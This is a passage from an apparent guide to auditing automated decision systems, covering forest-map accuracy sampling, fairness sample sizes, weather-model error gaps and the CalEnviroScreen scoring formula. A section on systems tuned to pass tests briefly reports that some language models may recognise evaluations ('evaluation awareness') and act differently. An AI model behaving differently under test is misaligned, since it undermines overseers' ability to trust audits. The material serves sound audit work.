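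In one prototype for environmental enforcement, an error can pass unnoticed from one component to the next. *Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, November 2026) describes the system, which screens incidents at two coke plants of the steelmaker Tata Steel in the Netherlands. When a plant reports an incident, one component estimates where the wind carried the emission and matches it with air-quality readings and residents' complaints. Another component writes up the results in a paragraph, which a search component uses to retrieve relevant conditions from the plants' permits. A language model then drafts a report that cites the conditions, and at the end of the period it recommends whether to investigate.

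Jurkevicius and Hsu tested the prototype on 74 incidents from March 2025. With one version of the search, 43 of the 74 reports (58.1 percent) cited a permit condition that applied only to the other plant. The search retrieved the wrong plant's conditions because the two plants' conditions use much the same vocabulary. After they made the search take account of which plant each condition covers, the figure fell to zero. A common automatic test would have missed the error because it checks whether a report is faithful to the retrieved text, and a report that accurately describes the wrong plant's permit can pass. Even with the correction, a report can cite a condition that belongs to the right plant but has nothing to do with the incident.

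The final report also doesn't show some choices made in earlier steps. The wind data come from Schiphol airport, about 25 kilometres away, because nearer stations had large gaps. When several incidents happen within three hours, the system divides the severity of the air-quality reading equally among them. If there are three incidents, a reading six standard deviations above normal counts as only two for each, even if one leak caused nearly all of it.

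Jurkevicius and Hsu used only public data and found no public record of which incidents the inspectors thought worth investigating, so they could check the citations but not whether the recommendations were good. If the environmental service adopted such a system, it would need to record the inspectors' decisions from the first day, including the cases where they disagreed with the system.

### Systems tuned to pass a test

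Even an auditor with good access can be misled if the system behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen's emissions software is the best-known precedent. It recognised laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment, which was a black-box test under real conditions. Vadlamani and colleagues also cite a 1990s dispute in which the software company Pendragon challenged Sun Microsystems over CaffeineMark, a benchmark for the speed of Java programs.

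*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that one advantage of black-box audits is that the answers are sure to match how a system behaves in practice. The Volkswagen case shows that this is true only if the system cannot recognise the auditor. Reading the code may not help with a trained classifier either, because it may have no separate line that detects a test.

A vendor can also tune a system to a test unintentionally. Suppose the forest-alert auditor gives the vendor the 20 orchard pictures from the first audit, the vendor adds them to the training data, and the auditor then reuses them in the next test. The classifier could get all 20 right and still wrongly flag most other orchards. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change a system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor should therefore keep some pictures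 back, draw new ones for each audit, and compare the test results with the false flags that inspectors find in ordinary weeks. If the classifier flags 5 percent of orchards in the test but half of those in the field, the test is no longer a reliable measure of its error rate in use.

Some language models are also harder to audit because they can detect from a task's wording that it is probably a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes.

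### Gaps in audit tools

Auditors have many software tools and templates for some parts of their work and very few for others. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools and interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build audit tools. Some tools fall into more than one category. The catalogue lists 194 tools for setting and managing standards, such as checklists and documentation templates, 126 for analysing performance, 45 for discovering harms, 43 for collecting data, 14 for organising a response to audit findings, 13 for giving auditors access to proprietary models or data, and 2 for communicating results. It covers tools up to September 2023.

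Many of the people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed had adapted existing tools or built their own. They also cite an earlier survey of 152 auditors, in which 62 percent used existing tools but only 7 percent followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Without a standard framework, it is hard to compare one auditor's results with another's.

The imbalance matters because calculation is rarely the hard part of an audit. Once the forest-alert auditor has reliable outcomes for parcels in both districts, free software can compute the false positive rates in seconds. To get those outcomes, the auditor needs the agency's permission, a vehicle, and inspectors with time to visit land the system never flagged.

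## Measuring errors across places and groups

Even an auditor who can visit unflagged land cannot visit the whole forest, so they have to choose which sites to sample and estimate errors from those. A badly drawn sample can make a poor map look excellent, and a small one can hide a large difference in error rates between groups.

### Estimating what a map misses

Suppose the invented forest-alert agency is responsible for 100,000 hectares, of which its classifier maps 2,000 as cleared and 98,000 as intact. If the auditor picked 700 points at random from the whole area, only about 14 would fall in the mapped clearings. Stratified random sampling avoids this. The auditor divides the land into parts, or strata, and draws a chosen number of points at random within each. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, calls this a widely recommended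 general-purpose design.

The auditor puts 200 points in the mapped clearings and 500 in the land mapped as intact, and an inspector visits them all:

| | Mapped as cleared | Mapped as intact |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 2,000 ha | 98,000 ha |
| Points checked | 200 | 500 |
| Points that proved to be cleared | 160 (80%) | 5 (1%) |
| Estimated area truly cleared | 1,600 ha | 980 ha |

The best estimate of the cleared area is therefore 2,580 hectares, rather than the 2,000 on the map. The map's precision, which mappers call user's accuracy, is 80 percent. Its recall, called producer's accuracy, is 1,600 divided by 2,580, or 62 percent, so it misses 38 percent of the clearing. Its overall accuracy is still 98.6 percent because it labels nearly all of the intact forest correctly. A map that labelled every hectare intact would have an overall accuracy of 97.4 percent.

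The calculation works only if the auditor weights the points by area. Each point in the intact stratum represents 196 hectares, and each point in the mapped clearings represents 10. An auditor who only counted points would find 160 of 165 clearings on the map and report a recall of 97 percent.

The points also have to be chosen at random because, according to the guide, this kind of assessment gets its validity from random selection and not from assumptions about the model. If inspectors replaced distant points with ones near a road, the 1 percent would describe only land near roads.

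### The uncertainty in rare misses

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer, so the auditor should report a range. For two strata with areas A₁ and A₂, the standard error of the estimated cleared area is

SE = √[A₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/(n₁ − 1) + A₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/(n₂ − 1)]

Here p is the share of points in a stratum that proved to be cleared, and n is the number of points checked there. The standard error is 57 hectares for the mapped clearings and 437 for the intact land, which combine to 440. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±860 hectares.

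Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the five missed points. Checking 2,000 points in the intact land instead of 500 would shrink the interval to about ±440 hectares, while checking 800 points in the mapped clearings instead of 200 would hardly change it. Deployers, however, tend to check the places the system flagged.

The ±860 is itself approximate because the sample contains so few misses. An exact calculation for 5 points out of 500 gives a missed area between about 320 and 2,270 hectares, so the map could be missing anywhere from 17 to 59 percent of the clearing. A director who hears only "38 percent" will think the auditor's estimate is more precise than it is.

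Auditors can get a more precise estimate from the same number of visits. The clearings a map misses tend to be close to the ones it detects, so the guide describes treating the area around detected clearings as a separate stratum. Suppose 10,000 of the 98,000 hectares mapped as intact lie near a mapped clearing. The auditor checks 100 points there and finds 8 cleared, then checks 400 points in the other 88,000 hectares and finds 1 cleared. The estimate is 2,620 hectares, almost the same as before, but the interval narrows from ±860 to about ±700 hectares.

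### The EU's forest map

The European Union's deforestation regulation covers coffee, cocoa, palm oil and several other commodities. Importers must show that their products do not come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. To help them assess the risk, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) publishes a map of the world's forests in 2020. Google Earth Engine's *EC JRC global map of forest cover 2020, V3*, the map's catalogue page, describes its use as optional and not legally binding, and defines forest to exclude farmland, even if the trees are tall and dense. Coffee growing under shade trees is therefore not forest, but it looks like forest from above. If the map labels it as forest, a farmer who replants old coffee bushes can appear to have cut down a forest.

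In *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026) used satellite data to map the continent's tree crops and compared the result with the EU's map. On their reference samples of tree crops, error rates were 43 percent for version 1 of the EU's map, 10 percent for version 2, and 4 percent for their own map.

The researchers, several of whom work at Google, were comparing a rival product with their own, and their sample favours theirs. They found tree crops at 1,327 sample points, but 1,277 of these were in the stratum their own map had labelled as tree crops, so the map could have missed only the other 50, or 4 percent. After Jiang and colleagues weighted the points by area, their map's producer's accuracy was 66 percent in the countries with enough tree crops for a stable estimate, which means it missed about a third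 of the tree crops there. Four of the 50 misses came from 1,732 points that represent 1.8 billion hectares, or about a million hectares per point. This is the problem of the five missed points on a continental scale.

The EU map's error rates come from the same points. Most of these are tree crops that the rival map could detect, so the EU map's error rate across all tree crops may well be higher than 10 percent. The drop from 43 to 10 percent is better evidence, because both figures come from testing versions of the same map on the same sample.

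According to Jiang and colleagues, most of the remaining errors in the EU's forest map are in areas dominated by smallholders. Between versions 1 and 2, the area that the EU's map labelled as forest and theirs labelled as tree crops fell by 53 percent in Brazil and 50 percent in Chile, but by only 12 percent in Colombia, which has many small coffee farms. Version 2 generally classifies Colombia's large oil palm plantations correctly but often labels small plots of shaded coffee as forest. This evidence consists of country totals and example images, not error rates by farm size. Some of the disagreement must also come from errors in Jiang and colleagues' map, since about 30 percent of what it marks as tree crops in Colombia is something else. They acknowledge that comparing two maps cannot replace collecting ground truth where the maps disagree.

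The JRC's own test of version 2 was broader, with 21,752 sample locations worldwide. In *GFC2020*, Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) estimated an overall accuracy of 91 percent. Of the land mapped as forest, 18 percent was not forest, a share that ranged from 12.5 percent in Asia to 24.6 percent in Africa. An importer who read only the global figures would not know that a forest label is wrong about twice as often in Africa as in Asia. Bourgoin and colleagues too name shaded coffee as a source of error. An earlier report on the same test, *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020* (Colditz, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2025), found clusters of errors in open dry forests such as those of eastern Brazil.

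The JRC completed version 3, which supersedes version 2, in November 2025. Its May 2026 report (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison*) gives a higher accuracy for the new version. A new test on smallholdings is needed to show whether accuracy improved as much for shaded coffee as for other land.

### Unreliable and missing ground truth

All of these figures depend on knowing what is on the ground. Both teams got their reference labels from people who looked at detailed images, because visiting thousands of places on several continents would cost too much. At the JRC, a separate group of experts re-examined 4,000 of the locations, including all those where the first expert had been unsure, and the two groups agreed on 92.8 percent. The 7.2 percent disagreement is almost as large as the map's error rate of 8.5 percent, although the difficult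 cases probably inflate it. Jiang and colleagues looked at 300 places where their map showed tree crops on land that had lost tree cover. They judged that 36 percent were forest that had become tree crops and 35 percent were replanting on existing farms, mostly small ones, but they couldn't classify 23 percent.

Small labelling errors matter most for rare events. If the people checking the agency's 500 intact points wrongly labelled one intact point in a hundred as cleared, they would produce about five "missed clearings" even if the map had missed nothing. The estimate of 980 missed hectares would then be entirely due to labelling errors. A second person should therefore label all 500 points without seeing the first person's answers. Rechecking only the five points labelled as cleared could remove misses from the count, but it could not find any that the first person overlooked.

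Points that inspectors can't reach are a different problem. Suppose a landowner or a flooded road keeps them away from 25 of the 500 points, and they find 5 clearings among the rest. The region then has between about 2,580 cleared hectares, if all 25 points are intact, and about 7,480, if all 25 are cleared. The truth is probably much closer to the lower figure, but a landowner who has cleared forest illegally has a good reason to keep inspectors out. The auditor can look at images of those points and should publish both limits.

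A shortage of ground truth sometimes determines where a system can be tested. In *deFOREST*, Castrillón-Candás, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that detects forest loss by combining ordinary satellite images with radar, which works through cloud. They tested it in the Brazilian Amazon on 1,000 sample locations, which eight trained researchers labelled and cross-checked. The method would be especially useful in cloudier places such as Gabon or Indonesia, but the team would have had too few clear images there to establish what had happened, so they simulated cloudier conditions by removing images at random from the Brazilian data. This is a sensible substitute, though it can't reproduce Gabon's trees, terrain or felling methods.

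Statistical methods can also get more information from a small amount of ground truth. Prediction-powered inference starts with the result from a large set of predictions and corrects it by the average error in a small checked sample. In the forest example, the map shows 2,000 hectares of clearing, and the sample indicates that 400 of these are false and another 980 are missing, so the corrected total is 2,580. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) shows that this method and the usual area estimate give similar confidence intervals when the map is large. Prediction-powered inference can also correct estimates of relationships, such as how much clearing increases near roads, but it still needs a random sample of real observations.

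### How many cases a comparison needs

An auditor who wants to know whether a system makes more errors for one group than for another needs enough checked cases in both. The kind of error to compare depends on the criterion, as an earlier section explained. The usual test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups had the same error rate. Auditors conventionally call a gap significant if the p-value is below 5 percent. The test's power is the probability that it will detect a real gap of a given size.

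For two equally large groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases per group that gives a power of 80 percent is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Halving the difference between two error rates roughly quadruples the number of checked cases the auditor needs in each group to tell them apart. Distinguishing 10 percent from 20 percent takes about 200 cases per group, 10 from 15 percent about 680, and 10 from 12 percent more than 3,800.

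To compare recall, the auditor needs 200 parcels in each group where illegal clearing has actually taken place, because recall is measured only on those parcels. If 5 percent of parcels have been illegally cleared, a simple random sample would have to include about 4,000 parcels per group to contain that many.

Groups are also rarely the same size, and Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) say in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that earlier guidance left this out. Suppose the error rate is 20 percent on small farms and 10 percent elsewhere. If the auditor can check only 150 cases on small farms, they would need about 430 elsewhere to have 80 percent power to detect the difference. With only 100 cases on small farms, no number of cases elsewhere would be enough, because the uncertainty about the small farms alone is too great.

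A very small group can't produce a statistically significant result, however high its error rate, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out. Suppose half of all flags in a region are false, and a village receives four flags, all of them false. Chance alone would produce that result one time in 16, or about 6 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent limit for significance even though every flag was wrong.

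### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose an auditor checks 50 cases in each of two groups and finds 5 errors in the first and 10 in the second. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 points higher in the first group to 24 points higher in the second, so the data are consistent with equal error rates and also with very unequal ones. A deployer might still announce that the audit found no evidence of unequal treatment. If the true rates were 10 and 20 percent, an audit of this size would miss the gap about seven times in ten.

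In an experiment reported in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers planted the same gap of 15 percentage points in groups of different sizes. Their method detected the gap in about 9 percent of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95 percent when it had 120. They recommend treating a group with no detected gap as unresolved, and publishing its size, its raw gap and the smallest gap the test could have found.

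Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) reached a similar view in *KAISEN* by testing an audit procedure on synthetic patient data. Error rates differed by 11 percentage points between age groups, but the difference was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The audit could reliably detect only gaps of at least 33 points, so the result was not evidence that the model treated ages equally. An audit can also find no problem because it examined the wrong thing. When Roy and colleagues gave a diagnostic tool the wrong data columns to check, it missed the cause in all 48 cases where they had planted one, and its output gave no sign of the failure.

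An auditor who wants to conclude that two groups have about the same error rate must first decide how large a gap would be tolerable, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. If both rates are really 10 percent and the limit is five points, the auditor needs about 750 checked cases per group for an 80 percent chance of showing this. Deployers who want to claim equal treatment therefore need more evidence than critics who want to prove a large gap. The orchard audit described earlier needed far fewer cases because the gap it found was 40 points, plus or minus 7.

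For groups that will never be large enough to measure reliably, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests pooling them with similar groups or using evidence about the process, such as which features the system uses and how staff apply it. If a village has only six farms and all are orchards, a vendor's datasheet that lists no orchards is more informative than six inspections could be.

### Testing many groups

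An auditor who tests many groups is likely to find some differences that are due to chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Combining categories quickly increases the number of groups, as 4 districts, 3 farm sizes and 5 languages make 60 combinations. Checking the same groups every month creates a similar problem, which a later section covers.

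The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.25 percent to count. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent, but telling a 10 percent rate from a 20 percent rate then takes about 375 cases per group instead of about 200. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues used, is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor reports. The auditor ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with limits of 0.25 percent, 0.5 percent and so on up to 5 percent. The auditor finds the last p-value below its limit and reports the gap it belongs to, along with every gap ranked before it.

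Either correction makes real gaps harder to find, so a deployer that wants to hide them might prefer a long list of groups. Auditors can do better by choosing a few main comparisons before the audit and treating any other gap as tentative until they test it on new data, as the forest-alert auditor did with the small-farm pattern.

Auditors who test fewer groups may also miss the largest gaps. In Roy and colleagues' data, these were between groups defined by combinations of characteristics, such as race and insurance status. The smallest of these groups had only 30 to 45 patients, and the researchers had not planned to test them, so they described the gaps without claiming them as findings.

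### Weather forecasts by country and income

Weather models are usually judged by their average error over the whole planet, which can hide large differences between countries. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) presents software that calculates a model's error separately by country or territory, by region, by national income, and by land or water.

The study tested six AI weather models from 2022 to 2024, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, on forecasts starting every 12 hours throughout 2020 and extending up to ten days ahead. The forecasts covered temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level and a measure of air pressure patterns higher up. The study measured error as root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

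Masi and Balestriero summarise inequality in two ways. One is the greatest difference between any two groups, which captures the worst case but depends on only two of them. The other is the variance of the groups' errors, which reflects all of them but is harder to interpret. All six models had unequal errors on every division, and the gaps grew with the length of the forecast. These are the greatest differences in temperature error, in degrees Celsius, for GraphCast and for FuXi, the most even of the models at longer range:

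| Forecast length | GraphCast, countries | FuXi, countries | GraphCast, income groups | FuXi, income groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 days | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 7 days | 2.86 | 2.64 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| 10 days | 4.51 | 3.91 | 2.06 | 1.60 |

At 12 hours, four of the six models did worst in low-income countries for both variables, with one negligible exception. But from 48 hours onwards, every model's errors were larger in richer countries, which Masi and Balestriero describe as a bias against high-income countries.

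The way error is measured may partly explain that. Many low-income countries are in the tropics, where temperatures change little from day to day. If the temperature is normally within one degree of the seasonal average, a forecast with an error of 0.8 degrees is hardly better than using that average. An error of two degrees can be very good where temperatures often swing by ten. An auditor should also compare each forecast with a simple alternative, such as the seasonal average for that place.

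Masi and Balestriero's ground truth was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Where observations are sparse, ERA5 depends more on its model, so the test there partly compares one model with another. All six AI models were also trained on ERA5 data, though not on data from 2020. Readings from local weather stations would be a more independent check, but the countries with the weakest evidence tend to have the fewest stations.

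Other research suggests the opposite. The review *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) cites work by Linsenmeier and Shrader in which seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries were more accurate than one-day forecasts in poor ones. It also cites a newer test of AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. AIFS improved on the centre's conventional model overall, but wealthier and more densely populated regions gained more. The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because a region can have a small error in degrees and still gain little from a new model. The safest conclusion is that accuracy varies greatly by place and that which countries seem worst off depends on the measure.

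Neither of SAFE's inequality measures shows whether forecasts are accurate. A model that was five degrees wrong everywhere would get a perfect score of zero on both, and a developer could reduce the gap between groups by making the best forecasts worse. An audit should report each group's error alongside the gap, so that readers can see whether anyone benefits when the gap shrinks.

### Missing group data

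SAFE divides people by their country's income because weather models contain no data on who relies on their forecasts. It therefore can't show whether poor people within a country get worse forecasts than rich ones. Many auditors also lack data about the people affected, because the deployer never asked them about their ethnicity, income or language, often to protect their privacy.

A common substitute is the make-up of the area where people live, as in the study of Clean Water Act inspections. This makes gaps look smaller than they are. Suppose 30 percent of flags on land held by Indigenous farmers are false, compared with 10 percent on other land. The auditor doesn't know who holds which farm, only that Indigenous farmers receive 60 percent of the flags in one district and 20 percent in another. In that case, 22 percent of flags would be false in the first district and 14 percent in the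 second, so the 20-point gap between groups would appear as an 8-point gap between districts. The auditor would need to check about 360 flags per district to detect the smaller gap, but only about 60 per group to detect the larger one if they knew who held each farm.

Cloud cover, for example, might also explain the difference between districts. If the first district is cloudier, all farmers there, Indigenous or not, could receive more false flags. Comparing farms within a district would separate the two explanations, but the auditor would need information about individual farms.

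The most direct remedy is to have inspectors or, preferably, the auditor's own staff ask landholders at the sampled points a voluntary question. This requires data on a few hundred people instead of a register of everyone. The auditor can keep the answers from the agency and publish only totals. People who distrust the agency may refuse to answer, and they may be the ones it treats worst, so the report should give the number of refusals in each district and the false-flag rate among those who refused.

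## Tracing what a system's outputs cause

Error rates show how often a system is wrong, but harm depends on what people do with its outputs and on what would have happened without them. If the officer at the hypothetical forest-alert agency deletes a false flag before anyone drives out, the flag does the farmer no harm. Even a correct flag saves no trees if the inspector arrives after the loggers have gone.

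Suppose two agencies use the same classifier to flag farms and get the same share of false flags. One phones the landholder, while the other forbids replanting until an inspector has visited. The second agency causes far more harm, even though its error rate is the same. To estimate that harm, an auditor has to compare what happened to the flagged farms with what would have happened without the flags. Nobody can observe the latter, so the auditor needs to use other farms, or the same farms at another time, as a stand-in.

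### Three designs for estimating effects

In a randomised rollout, the deployer draws lots to decide who gets the system first. If the forest-alert agency can equip only 20 of its 40 patrol areas this year, it can pick them by lot and keep the old road patrols in the other 20. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure, so if they later differ greatly, the alerts are probably the cause. The auditor should have people map the clearing in all 40 areas from satellite images, because inspectors' reports will show more clearing wherever inspectors go more often.

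Suppose illegal clearing averages 30 hectares in the areas with alerts and 36 in the others. The alerts saved six hectares per area only if alerts in one area don't affect clearing in another. If every area would otherwise have lost 33 hectares, and loggers moved three hectares of clearing from each area with alerts to one without, the auditor would find the same difference even though the agency had saved no forest. Using larger areas with gaps between them reduces this problem.

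Auditors can study a system that is already running by comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose the agency inspects every parcel with a risk score of 70 or more. A parcel that scores 70.2 hardly differs from one that scores 69.8, except that it gets a visit. If farmers just above the cut-off start replanting nine days later than those just below it, the visits probably caused the delay. This assumes that the two groups would have fared alike without the visits, which is false if something else also changes at 70, such as eligibility for a grant, or if somebody can adjust scores to move chosen parcels across the cut-off. An unusual cluster of parcels just above 70 could be a sign of such adjustments. The result also applies only near the cut-off, so visits to farms that score 95 might cause longer or shorter delays.

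If the agency switched on the alerts everywhere at once, the auditor can compare the change in clearing there with the change in a region without alerts, a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose illegal clearing fell from 500 to 400 hectares in the agency's region, and from 300 to 270 in a neighbouring region without alerts. The fall in the neighbouring region suggests that something else, perhaps lower timber prices, was also reducing clearing. Subtracting that fall of 30 hectares from the agency's 100 leaves 70 hectares as the effect of the alerts.

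This design assumes that the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the system. Similar trends in earlier years support the assumption but can't prove it. The auditor must also decide whether "parallel" means the same fall in hectares or the same percentage fall. If it means the same percentage fall, the agency's region would have dropped by 10 percent to 450 hectares without the alerts, so the alerts saved only 50 hectares.

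### The CalEnviroScreen formula

California uses a score cut-off to allocate environmental money, which gave researchers a chance to measure the effects of a public scoring tool. CalEnviroScreen ranks the state's census tracts (small areas used for population statistics) by their pollution and their residents' vulnerability to it. State law reserves at least 25 percent of the revenue from California's greenhouse gas permit auctions for "disadvantaged communities", which the California Environmental Protection Agency (CalEPA) defines mainly as the quarter of tracts with the highest scores. The tool has helped direct $9.2 billion to these communities and other priority groups, according to CalEPA's *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026).

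CalEnviroScreen is a scoring formula and not a model that learned from data. People at the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), which is part of CalEPA, chose its indicators and weights. Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, audited version 4.0, which had 21 indicators, such as diesel pollution, asthma and poverty. The formula works as follows:

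1. Convert each indicator to a percentile rank among all tracts.
2. Average the ranks within four groups: exposures, environmental effects, sensitive populations and socioeconomic factors.
3. Average the first two groups into a pollution score, giving environmental effects half weight, and the other two into a population score.
4. Multiply the two scores and rank the tracts by the result.

The current version 5.0 still multiplies the two scores, as OEHHA's *Model & Scoring* explains.

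Huynh and colleagues rebuilt the formula from its public documentation and data. Their copy matched every designation and agreed with the official scores to eight decimal places, so they could change one choice at a time and see which tracts gained or lost status. Auditors elsewhere would often struggle to rebuild a formula this way, since many states' tools are new, under revision or inconsistently documented, according to the review *Encoding Justice with Data*.

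### How many tracts could change status

Rerunning a calculation with different reasonable choices to see how far the result moves is a sensitivity analysis. Huynh and colleagues varied three choices, which gave seven alternatives to the official formula:

| Change to the formula | Share of all tracts that change status |
|---|---|
| Average the pollution and population scores instead of multiplying them | 1.4% |
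| Add survey data on more health conditions | 4.3% |
| Use z-scores instead of percentile ranks | 5.4% |
| Make all three changes | 9.8% |
| Tracts that change under at least one alternative | 16.1% |

A z-score is a value's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. Across the indicators, the gap between the 60th and 80th percentiles is typically 0.6 standard deviations, while the gap between the 80th and 99th is 2.6. In percentile ranks, these gaps are almost equal, so extreme pollution adds little extra to a tract's score. But ranks are easier to explain, and they prevent one abnormal reading from dominating the score.

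Multiplying the pollution and population scores favours tracts that score fairly high on both. A tract with 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population has a product of 39.56 and narrowly misses the cut-off, while one with 6.5 and 6.1 has a product of 39.65 and qualifies. If OEHHA averaged the scores, the first tract would rank higher, with 6.75 against 6.3.

The 16.1 percent is about 1,300 tracts, a large number when only a quarter of all tracts qualify. There is no ground truth for disadvantage to show which designations are wrong, so the figure isn't an error rate. It also depends on which alternatives the auditor considers plausible, and adding an alternative can raise it but not lower it. Huynh and colleagues think their figure is probably too low for that reason, but a defender of the formula could reject some of their alternatives and get a lower one. A tract at the 75th percentile, near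 the cut-off, could move by 44 percentile ranks between versions, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th.

The 16.1 percent figure comes from the 2023 preprint. The abstract of the published article, *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024), describes the formula as "highly sensitive" but does not include that figure. It repeats the preprint's estimates of how much money is at stake.

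### What a designation is worth

Huynh and colleagues estimated the effect of a designation on funding by comparing tracts just above and below the cut-off, within about four percentile points in their main analysis. They used scores from version 3.0 and spending from 2017 to 2021, since version 4.0 was too new to have guided many projects. A designation increased a tract's funding by an estimated 104 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 62 to 145 percent. Over four years, the 2,007 designated tracts received an estimated $2.08 billion ($1.56 billion to $2.41 billion) more than they would have without the designation, for a total of about $4.1 billion.

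The estimate held up well under different methods. Comparing tracts over a wider range, fitting curves instead of straight lines, and dropping the adjustments for race and poverty gave estimates between 93 and 117 percent. Pairing designated tracts with similar undesignated ones, a method that doesn't rely on the cut-off, gave 83 to 93 percent. Leaving out high-speed rail, which benefits people far beyond the tracts it crosses, gave about 100 percent.

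The percentage is more reliable than the dollar total, because the cut-off comparison measures the effect near the 75th percentile. The total applies that effect to every designated tract, including those at the 99th percentile, which might have attracted money anyway. Because the reserve divides a fund and doesn't enlarge it, part of the gap at the cut-off may also be money that tracts below the line lost. Funding is only a step towards the programme's purpose, and LAist's *California spends billions based on this pollution tracker* reports that some environmental advocates aren't sure whether the projects reduce pollution. Finding out would require a similar comparison with air or water measurements as the outcome.

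### Trade-offs between groups

Because the number of places is limited, a change that helps one group usually causes another to lose its status. With all three changes to the formula, 400 tracts would have gained a designation, worth an estimated $632 million over the four years. On average, the changes favoured tracts with more people of colour in poverty but reduced designations among people of colour overall.

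Even an apparently obvious improvement can have this effect. The health part of version 4.0 covers asthma, heart disease and low birthweight. Adding cancer and kidney disease would be sensible, since pollution may contribute to them too, but each new condition would reduce the influence of low birthweight on the score. Low birthweight disproportionately affects Black infants, so tracts with large Black populations would lose designations.

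The asthma indicator counts emergency room visits, so it misses people with breathing problems who seldom go to one. When Huynh and colleagues replaced it with survey data on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more tracts with at least 30 percent foreign-born residents qualified. An official who chose between the two indicators on medical grounds alone would still shift money between communities.

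Equal weights also favor some indicators, because those that rise and fall together reinforce one another. Huynh and colleagues tested how well each indicator alone could separate designated tracts from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Education scored 0.91 and pesticide use 0.52. Heavy pesticide use therefore does little to get a farming district designated unless the district also scores high on other indicators.

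### Political manipulation

An insider could exploit this freedom. Huynh and colleagues used a computer to search for the combinations of weights, health data and scoring methods that would most help or hurt a political party. They assigned each tract to the party that held its state assembly seat. For the party with fewer designated tracts, the search found combinations that would raise its number of designated tracts by 39 percent or cut it by 34 percent.

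The researchers did not allege that anyone had done this. Their search allowed one indicator to count nine times as much as another, which would be hard to defend at a public workshop. A manipulator with more modest aims, who chose only among options that experts already consider reasonable, would be much harder to catch. Publishing the formula lets outsiders calculate who gains from each change, but it doesn't show them which alternatives officials tried and rejected, so an auditor should ask for those too.

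### Combining models

As a remedy, Huynh and colleagues propose designating any tract that qualifies under at least one of several models. CalEPA had already kept the tracts designated under version 3.0 when it adopted version 4.0 in 2022, and keeping them reduced the formula's sensitivity by 40.7 percent. Adding the researchers' alternative as a third model would bring the reduction to 71 percent.

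The third model would increase the number of designated tracts by 10 percent, so if the reserved sum stayed the same, the average tract would get about 9 percent less. That reduction seems justified to protect communities whose exclusion depends on a technical choice. However, combining models never removes a tract that qualified only because of a technical choice, and residents may find three formulas harder to question than one. Huynh and colleagues also mention tiered funding and lotteries weighted by score and uncertainty. Tiers would address the abrupt cut-off more directly, because a tract that slipped from the 76th percentile to the 74th would lose some of its money instead of its whole claim to the reserve.

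CalEPA's *Disadvantaged Communities (DAC) Designation 2026* (2026), which became final in September, again combines two versions. It covers the top quarter of tracts under version 5.0 and those that overlap by at least 25 percent with a tract designated under version 4.0, as well as tribal lands and tracts with very high pollution scores. In its July proposal, *Preliminary 2026 Designation of Disadvantaged Communities Pursuant to Senate Bill 535* (2026), CalEPA counted 2,259 tracts in the top quarter and another 436 carried over, and warned that too broad a definition would spread the money too thinly.

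This combination protects communities from sudden losses when the data change. It does less to address the choices that Huynh and colleagues questioned, because both versions use percentile ranks and multiplication. OEHHA says in its *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) that changing the weights or structure was not feasible for version 5.0 and that it will consider suggestions about weighting as it prepares version 6.0.

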